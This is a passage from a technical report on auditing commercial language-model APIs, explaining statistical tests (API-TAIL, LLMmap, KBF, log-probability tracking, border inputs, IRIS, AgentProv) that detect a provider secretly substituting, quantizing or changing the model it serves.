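If the claimed model wrote the reply at temperature T, each difference sₜ − Hₜ is zero on average, whatever text came before it. The differences are then uncorrelated, so their variances add, and dividing the sum of the differences by the square root of the total variance puts short and long replies on the same scale. Scores for genuine replies should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. For long replies, they should roughly follow a normal distribution, in which a score above 3 occurs about once in 740 draws.

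A model might write a ten-token reply by choosing at each position between a common token with a probability of 80% and a rare one with 20%. The expected number of rare tokens is two, which gives z = 0. Five rare tokens give z = 2.4, and six give z = 3.2. But a genuine reply has at least six rare tokens 0.6% of the time, about five times the bell curve's probability of a score above 3. Because the bell curve can be a poor approximation for short replies, *API-TAIL* sets its threshold by simulation instead.

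### Fitting one temperature to the batch

These scores are meaningful only if T is right. Suppose the provider honestly serves the model at temperature 2 and the auditor calculates scores at temperature 1. The rare token in the example then appears a third of the time instead of a fifth. In a reply of 100 such tokens, the average score is 3.3, so more than half of the honest replies would look suspicious.

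API-TAIL handles this by trying 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and choosing the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero:

T̂ = the T that minimizes |Σᵣ zᵣ(T)|

where r runs over the replies in the batch. The idea is that an honest provider's settings affect all the replies, so one temperature can absorb most of the shift. A few replies from another model don't move T̂ much. In the tests on Qwen3.8-27B, replacing 10% of short replies raised the average fitted temperature from about 0.50 to 0.57. With long replies it rose from 0.85 to 0.87.

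Statisticians would more commonly choose the temperature by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed replies as probable as possible. The derivative of log pₜ(yₜ) with respect to T is (sₜ − Hₜ)/T, so maximum likelihood brings the sum of the raw differences to zero. This gives more weight to long and unpredictable replies, because their raw differences vary more, whereas API-TAIL weights all replies equally.

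The two methods chose almost the same temperatures, but the small difference affected the threshold. With a repetition penalty or a default system prompt, more of the honest replies had high scores under maximum likelihood, so the auditor had to tolerate more high-scoring replies. For long Qwen replies, the threshold rose from five high-scoring replies to ten, and the power to detect a 10% substitution fell by 63 percentage points.

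### Counting the replies that still stand out

Once the temperature is fixed, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3:

K = number of replies with zᵣ(T̂) > 3

Even an honest endpoint will produce a few, and how many depends on its settings. Mei and colleagues therefore used local replies to simulate 2,000 honest audits under each of their 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For every configuration c in the list C, the auditor finds the 95th percentile of K, and the threshold is the largest of these:

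τ = max over c in C of q₀.₉₅(K | c)

The auditor flags the endpoint if K is greater than τ. An honest endpoint should therefore be flagged at most 5% of the time if its configuration is on the list. This limit doesn't apply to configurations that aren't on the list.

The calculation needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary. *API-TAIL* tested a version that used only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, the most that many endpoints reveal. For long Qwen replies, power to detect a 10% substitution dropped from 69% to 8%. The tokens that best reveal a substitute are often ranked far below the top 20 by the claimed model.

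### The trial on commercial endpoints

Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 ordinary endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google. They couldn't see which model each endpoint was running, so they assumed the endpoints were honest based on the providers' documentation and a check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. The false-alarm rates depend on that assumption.

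They sent short requests, with the temperature fixed at 0.5 and a limit of 30 tokens, and long requests, with the provider's default settings and a limit of 400 tokens. To measure power, they mixed real replies from a substitute's endpoint with replies generated locally from the claimed model. The main substitutes were Qwen3.6-27B (the previous release) and Gemma-4-26B-A4B (a sibling that activates only part of its weights for each token). The table gives results for 200 requests.

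| Claimed model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | Flag if K exceeds | Power, 5% replaced | Power, 10% replaced | Power, 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 7 | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 5 | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 8 | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

One Gemma endpoint had the highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%. This exceeds the 5% maximum that the threshold is meant to guarantee, which suggests that the list did not fully cover this endpoint's settings, but it is below the 10% limit the researchers had set for calling the audit valid.

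Less closely related substitutes were easier to detect. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced 10% of a model's replies, API-TAIL detected the substitution in essentially every simulated audit, regardless of the original model. At 5%, its power was still between 56% and 96%.

The near-failure against Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform occurred only with long replies, where power never exceeded 7%. With short replies from the same platform, power was 42%, higher than the 33% for the outside provider in the table. Since the short requests fixed the temperature, the platform's default settings may explain the difference. Those settings might, for example, make the older model avoid improbable tokens, so that few of its replies would score above 3. Whatever the cause, an auditor who doesn't know how the provider would run a given substitute can't assume that the test will detect it.

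The test also usually misses quantization. Endpoints that served 4-bit weights almost always passed when replies were short. When replies were long, the Qwen endpoints still passed, but the test flagged some Gemma endpoints in about a third of audits. The method wasn't designed to detect reduced-precision weights, because the list of legitimate configurations included them.

API-TAIL may also be poor at detecting a complete swap. If another model wrote every reply, a higher fitted temperature could account for part of the difference. The published tests replaced at most a quarter of the replies.

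### Why the older tests lost their power

*API-TAIL* also reports that, with 200 requests and 10% of replies replaced, both older tests had zero power on the short replies when using the same list of legitimate configurations. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the tests now had to tolerate far more variation.

In this comparison, each test's threshold had to be high enough that an honest endpoint would pass under any listed configuration, including other temperatures and penalties. Changing these affects every reply, and Model Equality Testing detects a temperature change almost every time. If its threshold is high enough to allow for such a change, the test also misses the much smaller effect of replacing one reply in ten. API-TAIL has the same problem without its temperature fitting. With T fixed at 1, its power fell to zero in three of the four settings, although fixing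 T made no clear difference for short Gemma replies.

Accepting even two precisions, as Gao and colleagues did, reduced the power of some tests. With that composite null and a stricter 1% error rate, character-level tests on Wikipedia passages had a power of 9% against the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B, compared with 38% for a single reference at the 5% level. With programming prompts and longer replies, power was still 100%.

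*AgentProv* (2026), which proposes a test based on the software tools a model chooses to use, independently compared two older tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test. Both distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open models. The researchers then kept the weights of five models fixed and added one of three system prompts, making 15 comparisons. Model Equality Testing flagged ten of these and the rank-based test flagged eight. A system prompt consisting of a single space was enough for Model Equality Testing to flag three of the five models. So both tests can flag an endpoint because of a setting that the auditor may want to allow, even when the weights are unchanged.

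The score of zero depends partly on how Mei and colleagues adapted their competitors' tests. They gave Model Equality Testing two replies per prompt instead of the usual ten. A separate check with ten replies per prompt also had zero power against two substitutes at rates of up to 25%, but it used the same kind of calibration. Gao and colleagues' own rule compares the endpoint with each legitimate configuration separately and might have kept more power.

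The list may also have been wider than the older tests needed. It included temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, although the short requests were set to 0.5 and the researchers had selected endpoints that applied the requested temperature. Under this calibration, neither older test flagged any ordinary endpoint in more than 0.5% of audits, so their thresholds were far stricter than these endpoints required. An auditor who can fix the temperature could use a shorter list and would probably detect more substitutions with either test. But the ρ² effect would remain, and with 200 requests it leaves little to detect if the substitute is a closely related model.

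| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Genuine replies from the claimed model; the weights are optional | The weights and 100 local replies to each prompt | The weights, probabilities for the whole vocabulary and a list of legitimate configurations |
| Replies from the endpoint | 200 to 250, ten per prompt | 100, one per prompt | 200, one per prompt |
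| Cost | Under $1 in fees for each set of prompts in 2024 | 100 requests, plus computing time for 10,000 local replies | Under 16 cents in fees and two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, plus calibration for each claimed model |
| Best suited to | Complete swaps between model families | Hidden jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning and some 4-bit versions | Replacement of 10% or more of replies by a different model |
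| What it misses | Small shares of replaced replies, many 8-bit versions and some swaps within a family | Most 8-bit versions and small shares of replies from a similar model | Quantized versions, and substitutes whose replies the claimed model rates as probable |
| Likely false alarms | Changes in temperature, spacing or system prompt | Changes in temperature or system prompt | Penalties or system prompts missing from the list |

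## Recognizing a model whose weights are secret

An auditor can't run OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own machine, so the reference has to be text from the developer's endpoint. Model Equality Testing can use such a reference, but it may wrongly flag an honest reseller that uses a different temperature or system prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for prompts whose answers depend strongly on the model and only weakly on its settings.

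### Identifying a model with LLMmap

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed *LLMmap* to identify the model inside an application, such as a company's customer-service chatbot. They borrowed the idea from Nmap, a program that identifies a remote computer's operating system by sending it unusual network packets and examining the response.

They began with about 50 candidate prompts. Some ask the model about itself, for example "Who created you?" Many models name the wrong company, but a given model tends to make the same mistake each time. Others make harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently and refuse under almost any system prompt. There are also ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages. A search procedure then picked the eight prompts that worked best together. The identification has four steps:

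1. The auditor sends the eight prompts and saves the replies.
2. A text-embedding model, which gives similar lists of numbers to passages with similar content, turns each prompt and each reply into 1,024 numbers.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, the endpoint's signature.
4. The program compares this signature with a stored one for each known model and names the closest.

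The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two signatures u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σᵢ uᵢ² · √Σᵢ vᵢ²)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose signatures had only two numbers, and the stored ones were (0.6, 0.8) for model A and (1, 0) for model B. An endpoint with the signature (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 with A and 0.80 with B, so the program names A.

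To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues ran 42 models under 75 random configurations each. They varied the temperature, penalties and system prompt, and in about a fifth of the configurations they added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. Training moved signatures from the same model closer together and those from different models further apart. In tests with settings the network hadn't seen, the closest stored signature belonged to the right model 91% of the time. A second version, which chooses directly among the 42 models without using stored signatures, was right 95.3% of the time with all eight prompts and about 90% with three.

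### When the true model is missing from the list

The version that scored 95.3% is a closed-set classifier, which always answers with a name from its list. If the endpoint runs a model that isn't on the list, the answer will be wrong, and the output won't show it. Choosing the closest signature has the same flaw. In the two-number example, an endpoint with the signature (0, −1) has a similarity of −0.8 with A and 0 with B, so the program would name B even though B's signature is unrelated to the endpoint's.

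Open-set identification allows for models that were missing during training. With LLMmap, an auditor can add a new model by running the eight prompts on it and storing the signature, without retraining the network. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by leaving each of the 42 models out of training in turn and adding only its signature, and accuracy fell to 81%. They also trained a separate classifier to decide whether an endpoint's signature is too far from every stored one to count as a match. It was right just over 82% of the time, so an auditor who relies on it will fairly often get a match for a model that isn't stored, or no match for one that is.

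If the endpoint runs a cheaper fine-tuned copy of the claimed model, and the list contains only the original, the program will probably name the original and the provider will pass. LLMmap's accuracy was lowest on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with a fine-tuned version called Smaug. If the program instead names a different model, B, the auditor can fairly report that, of the 42 models on the list, the replies most resemble B's. Reporting that the endpoint runs B would assume that the list is complete.

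An auditor who only wants to check a claim doesn't need to identify the substitute. They can measure the distance between the endpoint and the claimed model and reject the claim if the distance exceeds a threshold, but they have to choose that threshold.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and GPT-4o alternated mainly between 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner used ten such requests, for things such as numbers, letters, colors, animals and cities, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He put the resulting 40 prompts to 165 models 30 times each, or 15 times for expensive models. Collecting the replies, about 326,000 in total, cost $34.44.

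To compare two sets of answers, let pᵢ be the share of reference replies that give answer i, qᵢ the endpoint's share, and mᵢ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D = ½ Σᵢ [pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sides have no answers in common. The counts below are illustrative, with 20 replies from each side.

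| Answer | Reference | Endpoint | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 2 | 0.143 |
| 37 | 6 | 4 | 0.007 |
| 57 | 2 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 73 | 0 | 14 | 0.350 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 0.550 |

Most of the distance comes from the answer 73, which the reference never gave. If the endpoint had answered 42 ten times, 37 eight times and 57 twice, D would be only 0.008.

Bruckner averages D over the combinations and accepts the claim if the average is below a threshold. With all 40 combinations, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's replies and 0.463 between different models. The equal error rate, where the test rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one. An audit with 16 combinations takes 240 queries and costs at most a few cents.

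The same data are much less useful for identification. When Bruckner predicted each model's family, such as Claude or Qwen, from that of its nearest neighbor, he was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The 7.3% is also somewhat optimistic for a real audit, because both halves of each model's replies came from the same period and the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared the same model at two different providers, the median distance rose to 0.227, and the probability that a false claim produced a larger distance than a true one fell from 97% to 88%. He also had to exclude models whose reasoning before answering can't be turned off, because the visible word is no longer the model's immediate choice. These included OpenAI's o-series and some flagship chat endpoints.

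Most endpoints also report how many tokens a prompt contained, so an auditor can compare these counts with little extra work. Two models that divide text into tokens in the same way will give matching counts, apart from a fixed offset. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested this comparison on 24 pairs of endpoints, holding back half of them until the threshold was fixed. Matching counts were good evidence that two endpoints used the same tokenizer, but Chen rejected them as a test of whether two models belong to the same family. A reseller could also easily change the number it reports.

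### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting), the method for checking resellers mentioned earlier, uses facts that a model barely knows or gets wrong in the same way each time. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably answers 126°C when asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model keeps giving it.

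Questions about very common or very obscure facts work poorly for recognizing a model. In tests with four models, other models' answers about common facts matched the reference's 78% to 96% of the time. On the most obscure facts, the reference's answers matched its own earlier ones only 39% to 45% of the time. On the facts in between, the reference's answers matched its earlier ones 84% to 93% of the time, and other models' answers matched the reference's 44% to 79% of the time.

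To build a fingerprint, the auditor asks the official endpoint to propose little-known numerical facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. The auditor turns these into short questions, asks each one several times with different settings, and keeps only those with stable answers. The auditor can also drop any question that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

The auditor then asks the official endpoint all the questions again and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. From this they calculate p₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on its rate of self-contradiction. Finally, they put the questions to the reseller. If k of its n usable answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is

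P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

and the auditor flags the reseller if this is below 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, contradicted itself on about three of its 224 questions. The upper bound is then 4.4%, and the auditor would flag a reseller that gave 16 or more different answers. Using the upper bound instead of the observed 1.3% gives an honest reseller a considerable margin.

The study covered 16 models from eight families, with 105 to 681 questions for each. Because one request can include ten questions, an audit takes roughly 11 to 69 requests. The test caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price class as the claimed model, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions by a model in a higher price class, because a stronger model can often give the same facts as a weaker one. In September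 2026, an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of building the fingerprint.

Partial substitution is harder to catch, as it is with the tests that use weights. The researchers simulated a version of the test designed for mixed traffic, putting every question to the reseller twice. To be detected with 95% power, a budget model had to answer at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the range was 22% to 55%. All nine quantized endpoints that the researchers tried also passed the standard test. This suits an auditor who accepts reduced precision, but a customer who paid for full precision would need another test.

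### Detecting change over time

A reseller may pass a check and later switch models, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a check in one period doesn't establish which model answers later requests. The developer's own endpoint can change too. An auditor can look for both kinds of change by repeating the same measurement and comparing it with earlier results.

The first studies used benchmarks. In a 2022 paper, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services they tested, most of which did not yet run language models. Their 2023 study compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that OpenAI had openly labeled the versions as different. The 2023 study therefore showed how much behavior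 could differ between releases, but did not test for hidden changes. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

Repeated testing also brings back the problem of false alarms from checking until a result looks significant. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) solves this with a betting game. The auditor starts with a capital of W₀ = 1 and sends each new prompt to both the old version and the current one. A scoring program rates both replies for some property, such as toxicity. If the old version's reply scores b and the current one's scores b′, the capital becomes

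Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier rounds which scores are typical of the old version, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If nothing has changed and ε is zero, gains and losses cancel out on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game lasts. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore stops and reports a change when the capital reaches 20.

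Suppose the bracket equals 1.2 in every round. With no tolerance, the capital passes 20 after 17 rounds, and with ε = 0.1 it takes 37. Larger changes take fewer rounds to detect. But the test detects only changes in the property that the auditor scores. It also needs replies from the old version, so once a developer retires that version, the auditor can use only prompts whose replies they saved.

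### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost of monitoring by requesting a single token. Their prompt is the letter "x", and they ask for the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because the machine groups each request with different traffic. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests. If āᵢ is the average for token i in the earlier sample and b̄ᵢ the average in the later one, the distance over n tokens is

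S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Random splits of the pooled data then give a p-value, as in the earlier two-sample tests.

In tests on slightly altered versions of five open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across all the alterations, an altered model produced a larger distance than an unaltered one 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

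An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule in their field study. They compared neighboring 24-hour windows and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule made the monitoring far less sensitive than the laboratory test, so it probably missed many small changes.

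Even so, in more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three involved models with published weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

The main limitation is access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

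### Prompts on which two answers tie

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They call these border inputs. If the two scores differ by d and no other token comes close, the probability of the leading token is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

When d is zero, each token appears half the time at any temperature T above zero. Suppose a slight change to the weights raises d to 0.01. At T = 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which no affordable audit could detect. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to over 99.99%. At a low enough temperature, a tiny change to the model can turn an endpoint that gives two answers equally often into one that almost always gives the same answer.

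Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and small variations between runs can change the outcome of a near tie. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. As a reference, they collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs. Each later check requires only three replies per prompt.

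With only three replies per prompt, chance can look like a change in the model. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, all three replies will match a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. With five such prompts, at least one will seem to have settled on a single answer in 76% of checks. The researchers therefore averaged the distance over the prompts, and in the field they counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

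In laboratory tests, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that used only text reached 88% and cost $67 a year. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one of these from a public record. Together AI wrote in its changelog that on January 29, 2026, it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

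Border inputs are of little use for identifying a model. LLMmap is designed to find signatures that stay the same when the system prompt or temperature changes, whereas Chauvin and colleagues designed border inputs to detect any change, however small. Border inputs also fail if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor cannot see the first token.

### What an alarm means when the official endpoint can change

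A saved fingerprint goes out of date if the developer changes the model or how it is served. *KBF* built fingerprints for its 16 models in March 2026 and kept retesting the same endpoints. All 16 still matched after seven weeks. In the ninth week, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the developer's official service showed the same shift. A retest of 11 endpoints in September found that GLM-5's rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor still using the March fingerprint would have flagged an honest reseller that forwarded every request to GLM-5's developer.

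The auditor should therefore test the official endpoint again whenever a reseller fails, and compare three sets of replies: the official endpoint's earlier ones, its current ones and the reseller's current ones.

| Official endpoint, compared with its earlier replies | Reseller, compared with the official endpoint today | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Different | The reseller uses another model or different settings. |
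| Changed | The same | The developer changed something, and the reseller forwards requests to the official endpoint. |
| Changed | Different, but matches the earlier replies | The reseller still serves the older version. |
| Changed | Different, and doesn't match the earlier replies | The reseller uses another model or different settings, or the official endpoint is still changing. |

Only a comparison with the official endpoint's current replies can be evidence against the reseller. Even then, cloud companies also host some secret models under license, and their software may differ from the developer's. In one check, KBF accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6 through all five provider routes that the researchers tried, so these differences don't necessarily cause false alarms.

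If the alarm is about the official endpoint, the auditor has no independent copy to compare it with. Neither the log-probability method nor a border input can distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. The auditor can report that the endpoint's behavior changed between two dates. Whether the change breaks a promise depends partly on the model's name. A dated name usually implies that the model will stay the same, while a name such as "latest" implies that it will be updated.

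## Auditing a provider that may adapt to the test

The tests described so far work best when the provider treats an auditor's requests like everyone else's. A provider that expects an audit may recognize the prompts and answer them with the claimed model. It may also use another model for so few requests that a small sample gives little evidence of the substitution. In both cases, the endpoint can pass a test that works as designed.

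Cai and colleagues tested detection methods against providers that serve quantized weights, randomly mix in another model's replies, or handle benchmark questions differently from other queries. No method that relied on text alone was dependable under all of these conditions. Statistical tests on the text needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions such as 8-bit weights, and random mixing weakened them further. A provider can also earn the claimed model's benchmark score by using that model for the benchmark questions and a substitute for other queries.

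In the April 2025 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues rated log-probabilities as stronger evidence than text, limited mainly by how few providers return them. By the September version, they had concluded that log-probability methods fail too, because the values vary between runs of the same model on commercial systems. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that services don't always give the same reply twice, even at temperature zero.

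The September verdict seems too broad. Chauvin and colleagues' averaging method detects very small changes despite the noise, but it only compares an endpoint with its own past. When an auditor compares a provider with a reference on different hardware, the two systems also differ in consistent ways, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Prompts that look like a test

Many of the most informative audit prompts, such as asking for a random digit three times in a row, are unlike ordinary customer requests and therefore easier to recognize. *Contagious Fingerprints* tested this by training a simple text classifier on common kinds of audit prompt, including identity questions and requests for random numbers. The classifier recognized 98% of them while mislabeling 1% of real user requests. Placing the same questions inside natural-sounding requests lowered the detection rate to 46%. Factual questions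 in the style of KBF were the hardest to detect. The classifier recognized none of them before it was trained on any examples of them and 40% afterwards.

An auditor can counter this by using ordinary requests, as Zhu and colleagues do. The classifier recognized none of the 320 ordinary conversation turns that the study used for auditing. But replies to ordinary requests reveal less about the model, so the auditor needs more of them or a better way to score them.

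Auditors can also keep some prompts private and replace them regularly. *AgentProv* recommends scoring the private prompts separately. If an endpoint passes on published prompts but fails on private ones, the auditor has reason to suspect that the provider handles the published prompts differently. Private prompts also help guard against one model imitating another's fingerprint, which researchers have shown is possible. Each new set of prompts must be run on the reference as well as the endpoint, which roughly doubles the number of queries in an audit that could otherwise reuse stored reference replies.

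### The arithmetic of partial substitution

Suppose a provider substitutes another model on a share r of requests, chosen at random. The probability that n requests include at least one substituted reply is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 5% and n = 60, the chance that at least one reply is substituted is 95%. Detecting the substitution is harder than this figure suggests, because the auditor has to recognize the substituted reply, and the advertised model gives odd replies too.

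Say that 2% of the claimed model's replies look odd to the auditor's scoring program, and 50% of the substitute's do. Among 60 replies from an honest endpoint, at least one will look odd 70% of the time. An auditor who accused every provider that returned an odd reply would accuse most of the honest ones. The auditor therefore has to count odd replies and look for an excess. The expected share is

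p = (1 − r) × 2% + r × 50%

which is 2% for an honest endpoint and 4.4% when r = 5%. With 200 replies, a rule that flags eight or more odd ones has a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. The table shows its power.

| Share substituted | Chance that the sample contains a substituted reply | Chance that the rule flags the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 13% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 66% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

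At a 1% share, the sample usually contains the evidence, but the auditor can't usually recognize it. API-TAIL counts suspicious replies in a similar way, and its power also fell steeply below a 10% share.

How fast the cost rises as r shrinks depends on how often the honest model looks odd. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* works out both cases. If the claimed model almost never gives a certain kind of reply and the substitute gives it with probability q, a single such reply is strong evidence. To keep the probability of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs about

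n = ln(1/δ) / (r·q)

requests. With q = 50% and δ = 10%, that is 93 requests for r = 5% and 185 for r = 2.5%, so halving the share doubles the cost. If honest replies of that kind are common, the excess has to stand out from chance variation. The excess grows in proportion to n·r, but chance variation grows only with the square root of n, so the required n is proportional to 1/r², as it is for the rank-based test.

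Before running the smaller audit, the auditor must establish that the claimed model almost never gives such a reply. According to the study, at a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 reference replies can support an audit of at most 16 requests, 3,000 can support 50, and 10,000 can support 166. These figures assume that none of the reference replies is odd. The 93-request audit would therefore need well over 5,000 reference replies.

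### Choosing the number of queries in advance

The same study proposes IRIS, a method for estimating how many queries an audit will need before any are sent to the suspect endpoint. The auditor asks models for random numbers or short random strings, and a classifier scores how atypical each reply is of the claimed model. In a small pilot with known models, the auditor averages the scores over batches of one to four replies and records how often a batch from the substitute model scores no higher than one from the claimed model.

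This error rate falls roughly exponentially as the batches grow. Suppose it is 30% with one reply, 15% with two and 7.5% with three. If it keeps halving, it will drop below 1% with six, so the auditor fixes the number of queries for that pair of models at six. In a test on six Qwen3 models, setting the number this way reached the target accuracy for 87% of model pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number. Both approaches averaged about nine queries.

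That is what detecting a complete swap requires. To test partial substitution, the researchers mixed real replies from 17 models and sent 80 queries per audit. IRIS detected the substitution in 30% of audits when 10% of replies came from the substitute, in 67% when the share was 20%, and in 85% when it was 30%. These averages leave out 54 of the 272 model pairs, because a check before the audit found too little difference between the two models' scores. Many of those pairs were closely related models, which are the substitutes an auditor might most expect.

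The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but for one pair it was 56%. A more cautious calculation lowered that maximum to 39% and the average power at a 30% share to 78%. The planned query budgets were also too small for partial substitution. In a separate trial, the researchers chose budgets averaging 112 queries, which should have detected a 30% share in 90% of audits, but only 18% of the usable pairs reached that target. They had calibrated each pair on about 33 replies, so the remedy is to collect far more reference replies, at the auditor's expense.

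IRIS can also estimate how much traffic the provider diverted, which matters to a customer asking for a refund. If f is the share of odd replies in the sample, and a and q are the shares expected from the claimed model and the substitute, the estimate is

r̂ = (f − a) / (q − a)

In the earlier example, 13 odd replies out of 200 give an estimate of (6.5% − 2%) / (50% − 2%), or about 9.4%. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, they can set q to 100%, which gives a minimum estimate of 4.6%. When the substitute was known, the estimates for individual pairs in the researchers' mixtures were off by about four percentage points on average.

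### Services that return actions instead of text

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling software tools such as a calendar or an email program. Some services return only the call, for example an instruction to create an event at three o'clock, and discard any text around it, so a test that compares wording has no text to compare.

AgentProv uses a model's choice of tool as its fingerprint. The auditor offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three ways of sending an email, and records which one the model picks. The auditor randomizes the tools' order and keeps their descriptions similar in length so that neither biases the choice. This is repeated 50 times for each of 20 situations. The test statistic is the squared distance between the shares of choices that each tool receives from the endpoint and from the reference, and the auditor sets the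 threshold by randomly reshuffling the choices.

The method matched the older text-based tests at telling models apart and was much less sensitive to hidden system prompts. In the 15 comparisons where only the system prompt changed, it raised one false alarm (7%), while Model Equality Testing raised ten and the rank-based test raised eight. The method's one false alarm came from a small Gemma model that changed the format of its tool calls when given a longer prompt.

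A full audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than $1, but it can miss substitution that affects a large share of requests. When GPT-4o-mini was substituted for GPT-4o, the test detected it at 60% of requests but not at 50%. For the corresponding GPT-5.4 models, it detected substitution at 70% but not at 60%. *AgentProv* presents this as a limit on how much a provider could save, but customers could still get the wrong model half the time. Because the statistic is a squared distance, substituting half the responses produces a quarter of the signal of full substitution. Using four times as many queries should roughly compensate for this and would still cost less than $4.

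### Conversations that change hands

An auditor who opens a new conversation for every prompt learns nothing about later turns, where a reseller would save the most by switching to a cheaper model. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so later turns use more input tokens. In the eight-turn dialogues that *Contagious Fingerprints* used, the last four turns accounted for 79% of all input tokens.

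A switch to another model is hardest to detect partway through a conversation, because the new model takes on some of the style of the earlier replies. In one study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the first four turns and another model answered the fifth, and a text classifier then judged whether the fifth reply came from Sonnet. The classifier recognized that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reply was not Sonnet's 97% of the time when DeepSeek had also written the earlier replies, but only 72% of the time when Sonnet had written them. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, detection fell from 87% to 54%. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four turns instead of Sonnet, detection of DeepSeek fell less, from 98% to 92%.

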